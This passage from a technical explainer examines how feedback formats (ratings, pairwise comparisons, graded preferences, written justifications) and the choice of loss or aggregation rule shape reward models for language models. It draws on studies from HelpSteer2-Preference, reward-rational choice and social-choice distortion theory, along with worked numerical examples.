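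There are other options besides ratings and plain comparisons. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested six interfaces with 360 people, who judged text summaries and color adjustments to images. They recommend showing several options at once and letting people rank them, with ties and with larger or smaller gaps between the ranks. This keeps some of the information in a rating while letting people see the alternatives. As in the 2023 study, different people used each interface, so differences between the groups could hide a small difference between interfaces. The paper dates from 2022 but was not published until 2026.

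### Scores first, a preference second

Some developers ask raters for both ratings and comparisons in one sitting. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a language model for businesses, describes a human evaluation in which raters score each of two answers from 1 to 5, label any failures, and then say which answer they prefer on a five-point scale.

Having raters score both answers before choosing between them makes them read both properly, and their preference can break a tie between equal scores. But it is a poor way to find out whether the two formats agree, because the scores influence the choice. Someone who has just given one answer a 4 and the other a 3 will feel some pressure to prefer the one with the higher score, if only to avoid looking careless. Asking raters to label failures may add to this pressure by drawing attention to faults, so that they choose a dull answer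 with no mistakes over one with a single obvious mistake.

Suppose that raters would prefer the answer they scored lower on 30% of pairs if they made the two judgments independently. If half the raters instead choose whichever answer they scored higher, the observed rate falls to 15%. The data look more consistent, but the raters' opinions are no more reliable. Asking for the preference first would not solve the problem, because the scores would then follow the preference. Having half the raters score first and the other half choose first would at least show how much the first judgment affects the second. A gap of some days between the two tasks, as in the study of paintings, should reduce this effect.

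Cohere uses ratings alone for part of its training data. Annotators rate two answers to each prompt, and the developers build preference pairs from answers with different ratings and drop the ties. If the ratings differ and the better answer did not receive the top rating, the annotator must improve that answer by rewriting it. This requirement could affect the ratings, because an annotator who is tired or in a hurry can avoid the extra work by giving both answers the same rating, which removes the pair from the preference data, or by giving the better one the top rating.

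## What the reward model makes of each format

Suppose a rater thinks answer B, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds a reminder to check recent sources, is slightly better than answer C, which gives only the name. The rater answers without noise and holds the same opinion in every format. A reward model trained on this rater's comparisons can still differ from one trained on their ratings, because the two formats record different information, developers train on them with different losses, and the training methods rest on different assumptions about how people turn opinions into answers.

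### What a label records

If the seven-point scale allowed decimals, this rater might give B a 6.3 and C a 5.9. On the actual scale, both round to 6 and tie. B wins in a plain comparison and is "slightly better" in a graded one. If the developer reduces the graded comparison to a chosen answer and a rejected one, B's narrow win over C looks the same as its win over A, which names the wrong president.

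Developers sometimes pay for this information and then throw it away. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give the example of Meta's Llama 3, whose developers collected four grades of preference, merged the top two and discarded the rest. The paper proposes turning each grade into a number z between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie. If P is the probability that the reward model gives to the first answer winning, the loss for one label is

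loss = −z ln P − (1 − z) ln(1 − P)

With z = 1, this is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. With z = 0.75, the loss is smallest when P is also 0.75, which happens when the scores differ by about 1.1. A tie (z = 0.5) pulls the two scores together.

The method assumes that the rating scale has no format effect, so that on any scale, the average label for a pair equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. To make the numbers meaningful, Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. But a rater who follows this guideline is predicting other people's opinions instead of reporting their own, which could change the labels.

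If the assumption holds, finer labels are less noisy. Suppose 80% of people prefer B. A one-bit label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If raters can also call a tie, scored as 0.5, they could produce the same average by choosing B 60% of the time and a tie 40% of the time, and the variance would fall to 0.06. Three of these labels would give as precise an average as eight one-bit labels.

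To test the idea, the researchers simulated labels with a strong reward model, trained two small language models on them, and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known.

| Options for each label | Accuracy, Llama 3.2 1B | Accuracy, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

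Most of the gain came from adding a tie option. On new pairs from the same dataset as the training data, the number of options changed the result by about half a point at most. The gains might be smaller with human raters, because the simulated grades reflected the strong model's estimate of how close each pair was, while a person's "slightly better" may be a poor guide to how many other people would agree.

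Another experiment kept the number of labels fixed and varied the share of ties. Accuracy on the familiar data improved when a quarter or half of the labels were ties, but accuracy on RewardBench showed no steady trend. Training failed when all the labels were ties, because a reward model can fit every tie by giving all answers the same score.

### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides human data in both formats. Raters first scored two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose one of six grades, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and wrote a justification. They could not declare a tie, but they could mark both answers as invalid.

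The pooled preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. As with Cohere's evaluation, asking for both in one sitting probably makes the formats seem to agree more than they would if raters gave them separately.

On pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, raters still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues take this as support for the idea that comparisons can separate answers with tied ratings. However, their pooling method can produce a consistent preference from random choices. Three to five people judged most pairs, and the researchers averaged the three most similar judgments. Suppose everyone thinks two answers are equal and picks one at random as "slightly better". Three raters will all agree 25% of the time. With four raters, at least three will agree 63% of the time, and with five, at least three always will. Random choices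 could therefore produce a figure like 45.5%, although some of these preferences may well be real.

The same selection affects the agreement figures. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.49 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.84 after the researchers kept only the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely, and to 0.88 after they also dropped pairs with no overall preference. The higher figures measure agreement among the remaining labels, so they are a poor measure of how noisy the raters were.

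### The same judgments under different losses

The Bradley-Terry loss can exaggerate a small preference. If a rater always picks B over C, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, from 0.20 at a gap of 1.5 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.002 at 6. The labels alone put no limit on the gap, even though the rater thinks B is only slightly better. With ratings and squared error, the gap stops growing when it equals the difference between the two ratings.

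Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using the strength of a preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Here g is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and σ(g) is the corresponding Bradley-Terry probability.

regular loss = −ln σ(g)

margin loss = −ln σ(g − m)

scaled loss = −m ln σ(g)

Suppose the reward model scores the preferred response 1.5 points above the other, and the rater said "much better". The regular loss is 0.20, the margin loss is 1.70 and the scaled loss is 0.60. The margin loss pushes the scores at least three points apart, while the scaled loss counts the judgment as if three raters had made it.

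The researchers trained a reward model with each loss, always starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested it on RewardBench.

| Human data | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | Squared error | 93.0 |
| Preferences | Regular | 91.5 |
| Preferences | Margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences | Scaled | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then preferences | Squared error, then scaled | 93.7 |

Changing the loss on the same preferences made a difference of 1.2 points, while the best model trained on preferences was only 0.3 points behind the one trained on ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses everything the raters recorded. A developer using only the regular loss might have blamed the comparison format for a deficit that came mostly from the loss. On safety questions, for example, the preference-trained model trailed the ratings-trained one by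 4.1 points with the regular loss and 1.4 with the scaled loss.

The two reward models can disagree despite their similar benchmark scores. If one is wrong on 7.0% of pairs and the other on 7.3%, they could disagree on as many as 14% of pairs or on almost none. The benchmark also can't show which format better captures preferences on questions with no right answer.

The two formats produce scores on different scales. A model trained on these ratings usually predicts helpfulness between 0 and 4, and each number has a meaning, such as "mostly helpful" for 3. The researchers' best model, which finished its training on preferences, gave RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to about 2.7. Subtracting one model's scores from the other's would therefore make them appear to disagree greatly even if both put every pair in the same order.

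### Reward-rational choice

Besides a loss, a learner needs a model of how people answer. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes one model for many kinds of feedback. It treats feedback as a choice from a set of options, which the person may never have seen listed, and assumes that people usually choose options with a high reward. The paper is about robots, but the idea also applies to AI answers.

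To use this model, a developer has to specify which options the person had and how each option maps to the robot's behavior. Jeon and colleagues call this mapping the option's grounding.

| Feedback | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviors shown | That behavior |
| Demonstration | Every behavior the person could have shown | That behavior |
| Switching the robot off | Switch it off, or do nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on |
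| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person expected |
| Instruction in words | Every instruction the person might have given | Any behavior that fits the instruction |

If r(c) is the reward of the behavior that option c stands for, the probability of choosing c is

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / (sum of exp(β r(c′)) over all options c′)

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the reliability β from earlier now called the rationality coefficient. When β is 0, people choose at random, and as β grows, they become more likely to choose the best option.

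In Jeon and colleagues' model, a thumbs down means that the answer was worse than the one the user expected. A user who is used to excellent answers might therefore give a thumbs down to a good one. If the developer treats that thumbs down as a low score, the reward model would learn that the answer was bad.

Developers can combine formats by multiplying the probabilities of all the raters' responses, with a separate β for each format. This treats the responses as independent given the true rewards, which is doubtful when a rater scores two answers and then immediately chooses between them.

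Each format's coefficient, β, determines how much its votes count. Suppose B and C differ by one point, and the learner has to infer which is better. Each vote for B then multiplies the odds that B is better by exp(β). If a format with β = 2 favors B by four votes, and a noisier format with β = 0.5 favors C by six, the totals weighted by β are 8 for B and 3 for C, so the learner should pick B. A learner that uses β = 1 for both formats gets 4 for B and 6 for C, and wrongly picks C.

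### When the coefficient is wrong

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the learner uses the wrong β. A simulated robot moved around a grid of colored squares and had to infer which colors a simulated person valued from that person's demonstrations, comparisons or emergency stops. One version of the learner always assumed β = 1, another estimated β from 20 pieces of feedback about rewards it already knew (five for each of four reward functions), and a third received the true β.

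When the feedback was very noisy, the learner that assumed β = 1 did much worse than the one that estimated β, which did almost as well as the one given the true value. Setting β too high also did more harm than setting it too low. Suppose a rater mistakenly picks an option worth two points less than the alternative. If the learner assumes β = 1, that choice has a probability of 12% under the true rewards, so the learner can treat it as a mistake. If it assumes β = 5, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, and the learner will favor other rewards that make the choice more likely. A β that is too low makes the learner learn more slowly from good feedback, but doesn't force it to fit every mistake.

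The coefficient β describes noise, so it can correct for a systematic bias only by accident. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who cared too much about immediate rewards, focused on the most intense moments, or were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. For demonstrations, estimating β helped with the first two biases but not with optimism and pessimism. A learner given the exact bias often did much better. The same limit applies to ratings of AI answers. If a format leads raters to favor long answers, a lower β makes the learner give that format less weight, but what it learns from the format will still favor long answers.

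The researchers also ran a study with seven people, using deliberately slippery controls to make demonstrations difficult. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Estimating β helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. In simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people made few mistakes but less informative when they made many, even with the same β for both. Giving the formats a fixed ranking therefore makes little sense without measuring noise.

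For AI answers, a developer could estimate β by telling raters exactly what to reward, such as answers that follow three checkable instructions, and counting their mistakes. The estimate might not hold for questions of taste, but it would be better than assuming the same β for every format.

### Six formats with simulated raters

Measuring how much of the difference between formats comes from the learner requires raters whose opinions never change. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated such raters in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. Six of their ten environments have a simulated body that learns to walk, run or swim, one has a robot arm that sweeps an object, and three are driving tasks. Each environment has a known true reward, such as one for moving forward. The researchers used this reward to generate feedback and to train expert agents, which supplied the demonstrations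 and corrections.

| Feedback | How the simulation produced it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | The total reward of a short stretch of behavior, sorted into ten equal bands | Squared error |
| Comparison | The stretch with the higher total reward wins; near-ties left out | Bradley-Terry |
| Demonstration | An expert's behavior wins against random behavior | Bradley-Terry |
| Correction | An expert's behavior from the same starting point wins against the original | Bradley-Terry |
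| Description | The average reward for a group of similar moments | Squared error |
| Descriptive preference | The group with the higher average reward wins | Bradley-Terry |

Ratings don't fit the reward-rational formula well. Metz and colleagues describe rating as choosing a number for one stretch of behavior. Every number then stands for the same behavior, so the formula would make all ten ratings equally likely. In training, they instead treated the rating as a measurement of the reward.

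For each format, the researchers trained reward models on 10,000 stretches of up to 50 steps, or on 10,000 groups of moments for the two descriptive formats. They trained new agents on the learned rewards and repeated the process with five sets of feedback. Without noise, several formats did about as well as comparisons or better. In three environments, agents trained with some formats matched the experts. In others, such as the swimmer and the four-legged "ant", agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward. The two descriptive formats were generally the best, although demonstrations did best in the swimmer environment.

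Descriptions probably succeed largely because they are more informative. A rating gives one rounded number for up to 50 steps, and the learner has to work out which steps earned it. A description gives the average reward for one kind of moment, which is much closer to what the learner is trying to estimate.

The researchers then added noise. They shifted the ratings and descriptions by random amounts. For comparisons, they disturbed the underlying rewards, so close pairs flipped more often than clear ones. For demonstrations, they disturbed the recorded positions and actions. In general, more noise lowered the correlation between the learned and true rewards. The correlation fell most for ratings and comparisons and was more stable for descriptions. For demonstrations, it started lower and changed less. Agents often performed well anyway, and moderate noise sometimes improved them, especially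 with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect the noise kept the reward model from relying too much on tiny differences between similar behaviors.

These results don't give a general ranking of how well formats withstand noise. The researchers tried to add similar amounts of noise to each format, but there is no obvious way to compare the size of a shift in a rating with the clumsiness of a demonstration. How much noise people produce in each format is a separate question.

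The correlation between the learned reward and the true reward was a poor guide to how well an agent performed. In the humanoid environment, agents came close to the experts even when the correlation was low, particularly with demonstrations. In the ant environment, the correlation was high but the agents did poorly.

A reward model can correlate poorly with the true reward and still identify the best answer. Suppose four answers have true rewards of 1, 2, 9 and 10, and a reward model scores them 4, 4, 1 and 5. The correlation is −0.25, but the best answer still gets the highest score. A high correlation can mislead because researchers measure it on behavior they have already collected, while training pushes the agent toward whatever scores highest, including behavior the reward model was not trained on. Two reward models can therefore disagree about many answers and still train equally good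 systems.

These simulated raters had no psychology, so they never missed an error, looked for an easily defended reason, or found a feature hard to judge on its own. Human format bias therefore cannot explain the differences between formats in this study. The differences must come from the information in each format, the loss, and the learner's assumptions, along with details of the simulation such as imperfect experts and the method of adding noise.

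A difference between reward models trained on human ratings and those trained on human comparisons therefore does not by itself show that people judged differently in the two formats. The best-of-64 experiment has this problem. It used the same loss for both formats, which ruled out one alternative explanation, but the labels still carried different information, which could also explain the difference.

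Metz and colleagues also averaged the scores of all six reward models. The average did as well as the best single format for the running "cheetah" but no better than a typical format for the two-legged walker. Combining formats can therefore help, but a poor reward model can make the average worse.

### Turning critiques into a training signal

A critique such as "B is right but wordy" contains no number that a loss can use, so the developer has to convert it into one or train a model on the words themselves. The reward-rational approach would treat the critique as a choice among things the rater could have written, so "wordy" becomes evidence in favor of shorter answers. This doesn't extend to an empty answer, because a rater who wanted one would probably have asked for it. Jeon and colleagues similarly point out that telling a robot not to go into the water doesn't mean it should stand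 still.

The hard part of using a written critique is working out which answers fit it. The descriptions in Metz and colleagues' study avoided this problem because each was already a number attached to a known group of moments. The study's good results are therefore not evidence that written critiques would work as well.

Wang and colleagues trained models directly on the text of the justifications in their dataset. Each model read two answers, wrote a justification and then named the better answer. For comparison, they trained a similar model to name the better answer without writing anything else.

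| What the model learned to write | RewardBench overall | Choosing between good and great chat answers | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full justification and verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Verdict only | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |

Overall, the justifications made the model less accurate, mostly in mathematics and code. They helped with chat answers, the category closest to what the raters had judged. The researchers caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks and that raters wrote free-form critiques, so a larger or more structured set could give a different result. Using up to three justifications per pair instead of one raised the overall score from 86.1 to 88.1.

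All these models were less accurate than the ordinary reward models trained on the same preferences, which scored at least 91.5. Lambert reports the same general pattern for language models that act as judges, including those trained to judge. Their written reasons can still help a person check the verdict.

None of this shows whether writing a reason changes a rater's choice. All HelpSteer2-Preference raters had to justify their preferences, so there is no comparison group that chose without giving reasons. Explaining a choice might make raters read more carefully, which would reduce noise. It might also lead them to give more weight to things that are easy to put into words, such as a factual error, than to qualities like tone. That would be a format effect, and decision research on easily defended choices gives some reason to expect it.

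If writing reasons only reduces noise, raters should repeat their own choices more often, but evenly split pairs should stay about evenly split. If it changes what raters value, opinion on those pairs should shift toward answers whose strengths are easy to describe. A developer could test this by randomly assigning raters to write a reason before choosing, after choosing or not at all. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that a reason written afterward may not describe what decided the choice.

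## How the format changes a group's choice

Reward models usually learn from many raters, who often disagree. A developer has to combine their judgments, and ratings combine differently from comparisons. The group's top choice can therefore depend on the format, even if every rater is perfectly consistent and holds the same opinions in both formats.

### Five consistent raters

Suppose five raters judge two new answers, A and B, on a seven-point scale. They also say which of the two they prefer.

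| | Rating of A | Rating of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three raters | 5 | 4 | A |
| Each of two raters | 1 | 7 | B |
| The group | 3.4 on average | 5.2 on average | A, by 3 to 2 |

A wins the comparison with 60% of the votes. Putting that share into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

0.6 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

s(A) − s(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

A reward model trained on the choices will therefore score A 0.41 higher than B, while one trained on the ratings with squared error will score B 1.8 points higher than A. These differences would be the same with 5,000 raters in the same proportions.

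The winner depends on how the developer combines the ratings as well as on the format. If the developer turns each person's ratings into a choice and counts the choices, A wins 3 to 2. A also has the higher median rating, 5 against 4. B wins only if the developer averages the ratings.

### What comparisons leave out and ratings assume

Rankings and plain comparisons are ordinal, meaning they record the order of preferences but not their strength. In the example, all five raters' preferences count equally in the vote, even though picking A gives three raters an answer they like one point more and two raters an answer they like six points less.

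Ratings are cardinal, meaning that the sizes of the gaps count too. But averaging them assumes that one person's 7 means the same as another's, and that a point is worth the same to everyone. Philosophers and economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison. A habit of rating everything high cancels out here, but a rater whose points are worth more than other people's can change the result. The three raters who prefer A give it three more points than B in total, and the other two give B twelve more points than A. A would be the better choice if a point from the first group stood for more than four times as much as a point from the second, and we can't rule that out from the ratings.

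Rescaling the ratings doesn't solve the problem, because the winner depends on the rescaling method. Setting each rater's lower rating to 0 and higher rating to 1 makes A win 0.6 to 0.4. Dividing each rater's two ratings by their sum makes B win 0.62 to 0.38. Both methods sound fair, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

The assumption is easier to defend when the scale has a shared standard, such as the number of factual errors. For matters of taste, a developer has to decide how much weight to give each person's feelings. Raters can also sway an average by exaggerating. If the three raters who prefer A gave it a 7 and gave B a 1, A would win by 4.6 to 3.4.

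### Distortion

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, has a measure of what ordinal ballots can cost. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, assumed that each voter has a utility for each option, a number for how much the voter values it. The distortion of a voting rule is the worst case, over all possible utilities, of

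total utility of the best option / total utility of the option the rule picks

If the ratings in the five-rater example are utilities, the totals are 26 for B and 17 for A, so the majority vote has a ratio of about 1.5.

The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Half the voters prefer option *a* and half prefer option *b*, so the rule could pick either. Suppose it picks *a*. The voters who prefer *a* may be almost indifferent, with a utility of about 1/2 for each option, while those who prefer *b* have a utility of 1 for *b* and 0 for *a*. Among 100 voters, the total utility is about 75 for *b* and 25 for *a*, a ratio of 3.

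With more options, the worst case depends on what the researcher assumes about utilities. Researchers commonly assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1. Under plurality voting, the option with the most first places wins. If there are m options and n voters, the winner has at least n/m first places, and each of those voters must give it a utility of at least 1/m. Its total utility is therefore at least n/m², while no option can have a total above n. The distortion is therefore at most m², or 16 with four options. No rule without randomness can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor. The best randomized rules have a distortion that grows roughly with the square root of m. The distortion of the Borda count, which gives an option points for every option ranked below it, has no upper limit.

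The bounds are much lower if voters and options are points in a space and voters prefer options that are closer to them. Researchers then compare total distances instead of utilities. The best guarantee for rules that don't use chance fell from 5 in 2015 to 4.236 in 2019 and 3 in 2020, which is the lowest possible for such rules. Rules that use chance can do better, and *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (2026) gives a guarantee of 2.5.

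This spatial assumption may suit political opinions better than AI answers. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out that it implies that if one person likes two options and another person likes the first, the second person must also like the other option. But two people can easily like the same short answer for different reasons and disagree about a long one.

Distortion describes the worst case, so it doesn't predict the usual loss. *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves* (2019) notes that some information about the strength of preferences is often available. A developer who keeps grades such as "much better" has some of this information, although the grades raise the problem of interpersonal comparison again.

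### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons follows the majority when there are only two answers, but it may not when there are three or more. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied reward models whose input omits something that affects the labels, such as who the rater was. They proved that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores rank the answers by Borda count, defined here as an answer's average win rate against the other answers.

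Suppose the five raters also judge an answer C. The three who prefer A put C last, and the two who prefer B put C between B and A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others by a majority, but B has the highest average win rate. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these win rates gives B a 58% chance of beating A, even though 60% of the raters prefer A. Adding C reversed the model's ranking of A and B, although no rater changed their preference between the two.

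In this case C's position is a rough measure of strength of preference, because the two raters who prefer B also rank C between B and A. But that depends on which answers are in the data. If the other three raters had ranked C between A and B, and these two had ranked it last, C would have helped A instead.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose one point of utility from seeing the information and 20% each gain ten. The information raises average utility by 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so training on them will make the chatbot mention it less.

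They also proved that this differs from ordinary noise. If the hidden influences add the same kind of independent random error to every answer, then under mild conditions and with enough data, the scores still rank the answers by average utility. In general, however, no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons, even with unlimited data. Fitting ratings with squared error does recover it, provided the ratings are the utilities the developer wants to average.

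Giving more weight to people with strong preferences isn't always desirable. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Distortion in training from preferences

The raters in these examples always choose the answer they prefer. Gölz and colleagues assume instead that each person chooses with Bradley-Terry probabilities based on their own utilities. Under this assumption, comparisons are more informative, because people choose less consistently when their preference is slight.

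In the five-rater example, if each rating point counts as one point of Bradley-Terry score, the three raters who slightly prefer A pick it 73% of the time, and the two who strongly prefer B pick A only 0.2% of the time. Overall, A wins 44% of the comparisons, so the noise makes the comparisons favor B, as the average ratings did.

That works only if everyone is equally noisy for a given gap in utility, which Gölz and colleagues assume.

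Even under this assumption, some of the loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues put all utilities between 0 and 1 and multiply them by β, the reliability coefficient from earlier. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

however many people take part. This is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5.0 when β is 10.

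The proof uses a population in which the best answer can't be identified from the comparisons. For example, with β = 5, suppose 20% of people have a utility of 1 for answer A and 0 for all the others. The remaining 80% have a utility of 0 for A and 0.1 for each of the others. A's average utility is 0.20 and the others' is 0.08, but when everyone's choices are pooled, A wins almost exactly 50% of its comparisons, and so does every other answer.

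Gölz and colleagues then compared training methods. RLHF uses a single reward model, while Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in comparisons across the population. The table shows how the worst case grows when β is large.

| Method | Main model can change freely | Main model must stay near its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
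| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most on the order of β² | Can grow exponentially with β |

Nash learning matches the best possible guarantee. RLHF can do much worse because a single set of scores can't fit all the win rates when people disagree. The scores fit the most frequently compared pairs best and may put rarely compared answers in the wrong order. If the main model must stay close to a starting point that favors those rarely compared answers, it may choose the wrong answer.

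Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the loss on real ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They treated the ratings as utilities and used them to simulate one noise-free comparison per person, so no one could answer differently in the two formats. They then checked how well each method served six overlapping groups, including groups based on age and coffee expertise.

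For the worst-served group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning that the best single mix of coffees for that group would have given it 28% more utility. Serving all four coffees with equal probability gave 1.12, and Brodkey and colleagues' method, which can serve different mixes to different groups, gave 1.08. These losses are small compared with the theoretical worst case, which has no upper limit when comparisons are free of noise. Still, some groups did worse with one learned mix for everyone than with all four coffees served equally.

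### Ballot formats in participatory budgeting

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects a city should fund. Cities use several kinds of ballot. On an approval ballot, voters pick a fixed number of projects; on a ranking ballot, they put projects in order; and on a knapsack ballot, they pick projects until the money runs out. The results show how changing the format affects a group's decision, although projects with prices are quite different from AI answers.

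Benadè, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Efficiency and Usability of Participatory Budgeting Methods*, asked more than 1,200 people online to choose among ten items for survival on a desert island, with a weight limit. In one study, 500 people each voted in one of five formats and also divided 100 points among the items, with half doing the points first. More than half of the approval ballots matched the same person's points exactly, as did over a third of the knapsack ballots. Rankings matched much less often, partly because a ranking of ten items can differ from the points in many more ways. People were generally far less consistent when they assigned the points first.

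In the other study, 720 people each used a single format. The researchers chose a set of items from each group's ballots and measured its value using the points assigned by another group. The sets chosen from approval ballots and from rankings by value for money lost less than 0.5% of the possible utility, while those chosen from rankings by value alone lost 8%. Value-for-money rankings led to a near-optimal group decision even though they seldom matched the individuals' own points, so consistency within a person is a poor guide to how well a format works for a group.

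The counting rule can matter as much as the ballot. In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) randomly assigned about 1,800 people to one of six ballot formats and one of four invented elections based on real projects. They counted the ballots under two rules. The usual greedy rule funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. The method of equal shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it together.

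The funded projects often changed with the format under the greedy rule but hardly changed under equal shares. Since the ballots were the same, the voters' psychology can't explain the difference between the rules. Part of the stability under equal shares may simply be due to the rule rarely funding expensive projects in any format.

Different people used each format in that experiment. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023), 180 Zurich students voted on the same 24 projects six times, using a different format each time. The students most often recommended ranking five projects. They thought this format and distributing ten points best captured their preferences.

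The best field evidence comes from *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024), which analyzed real city votes where some residents filled in a second, unofficial ballot in another format. In most elections, the typical voter's first ballot overlapped with their own second ballot at least as much as with anyone else's. The two ballots clearly reflected the same person's opinions, but no one repeated a format, so the study can't show how much a voter's ballots would differ from noise alone.

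In 13 of 17 elections, voters picked significantly more expensive projects on approval ballots than on knapsack ballots, and in two they picked significantly cheaper ones. The difference in cost per project averaged 4.1% of the election's budget. Gelauff and Goel then separated two possible causes.

- To isolate the rules of each format, they took a single ranking from each voter and worked out which projects that person would have picked on an approval ballot and on a knapsack ballot. Across about 30 elections, the projects on the approval ballots cost more by an average of 1.6% of the budget. The opinions were identical, so the difference came entirely from the limits that each format sets.
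- To isolate the effect of the interface, they compared real knapsack ballots with ones worked out from the same voters' rankings. In eight elections, the projects on the real ballots were cheaper by an average of 2.0% of the budget. The shift went the same way in seven of the eight, which suggests that seeing the budget changed people's choices.

These averages come from different sets of elections, so they don't add up to the 4.1%. They still show that changing the format can affect a result through the format's rules, people's answers, or both.

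The choice of format can also change who wins an election. In *Comparing Voting Methods*, Igersheim, Durand and colleagues (2022) asked participants to vote under several rules before the 2016 US presidential election. Clinton won under plurality and under instant runoff, which eliminates the weakest candidates in turn. The results suggest that Sanders could have won under approval voting or when voters scored each candidate.

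### Disagreement without a changed answer

In the five-rater example, the repeat disagreement is zero. No individual rater shows a reversal either, since all five prefer the answer they rated higher. By the definitions used here, there is neither rater noise nor a format effect. The reward models disagree because the raters differ and the developer combined their judgments in two different ways.

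A developer who mistakes this for noise may buy more labels, which won't help, or remove unusual raters, which could be worse. In the example with β = 5, raters agree on only half of the comparisons, so they seem to be guessing. But the people who strongly prefer A would give the same response about 99% of the time if they compared it with another answer twice. Removing them would exclude the people who have the most to lose.

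Mistaking the disagreement for a psychological effect wastes money in a different way, such as on redesigning the interface. Even with 25 judgments per item, as in *Artificial Hivemind*, the average rating can favor one answer while most people choose the other. Such a reversal does not by itself show that anyone's opinion changed with the format. Some of the reversals in the 2023 study by Bansal and colleagues, which pooled three people's judgments in each format, could have the same cause.

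If the same people rated both answers, a researcher can check whether the way of combining ratings explains the different winners by turning each person's ratings into a choice before pooling them. In the five-rater example, A then wins 3 to 2, as in the direct comparison. If the converted ratings and the direct choices still produced different winners, the way of combining them could not be the whole explanation, and the researcher would have to look for noise, a format effect, or differences between the groups of raters.

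## Missing comparisons, missing raters and rewards the data leave open

When incomplete data doesn't determine an answer's score, the score depends on other factors, such as the language model the developer started from or the random seed. Two reward models can then disagree for reasons other than rater noise or the elicitation format.

### Thin links between answers

A comparison graph has a point for each answer and a line between any two answers that raters have compared. Suppose A, B, C and D are four closely matched answers to one prompt, and raters have compared only A with B and C with D. If scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 fit the labels, then 1.0, 0.8, 5.5 and 5.4 fit them just as well, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the score gaps within compared pairs. No number of additional labels on these two pairs would show whether A is better than D.

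Now suppose raters also compare B with C, but only 10 times, against 100 times for each of the other pairs. If one answer wins with probability p, the variance of the gap estimated from n labels is about 1 / (n p(1 − p)), or 4/n when the answers are evenly matched. The gap between A and D is the sum of three gaps, so its variance is

4/100 + 4/10 + 4/100 = 0.48

The link between B and C has 5% of the labels but accounts for 83% of the variance. The standard deviation is about 0.7, and an error of that size would make the reward model predict that one of two equally good answers wins 67% of the time.

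Using the next 10 labels to compare A with B would reduce the variance only from 0.48 to 0.476, while using them to compare B with C would reduce it to 0.28. Comparing A directly with D would reduce it further, to 0.22, because it adds a second route between them.

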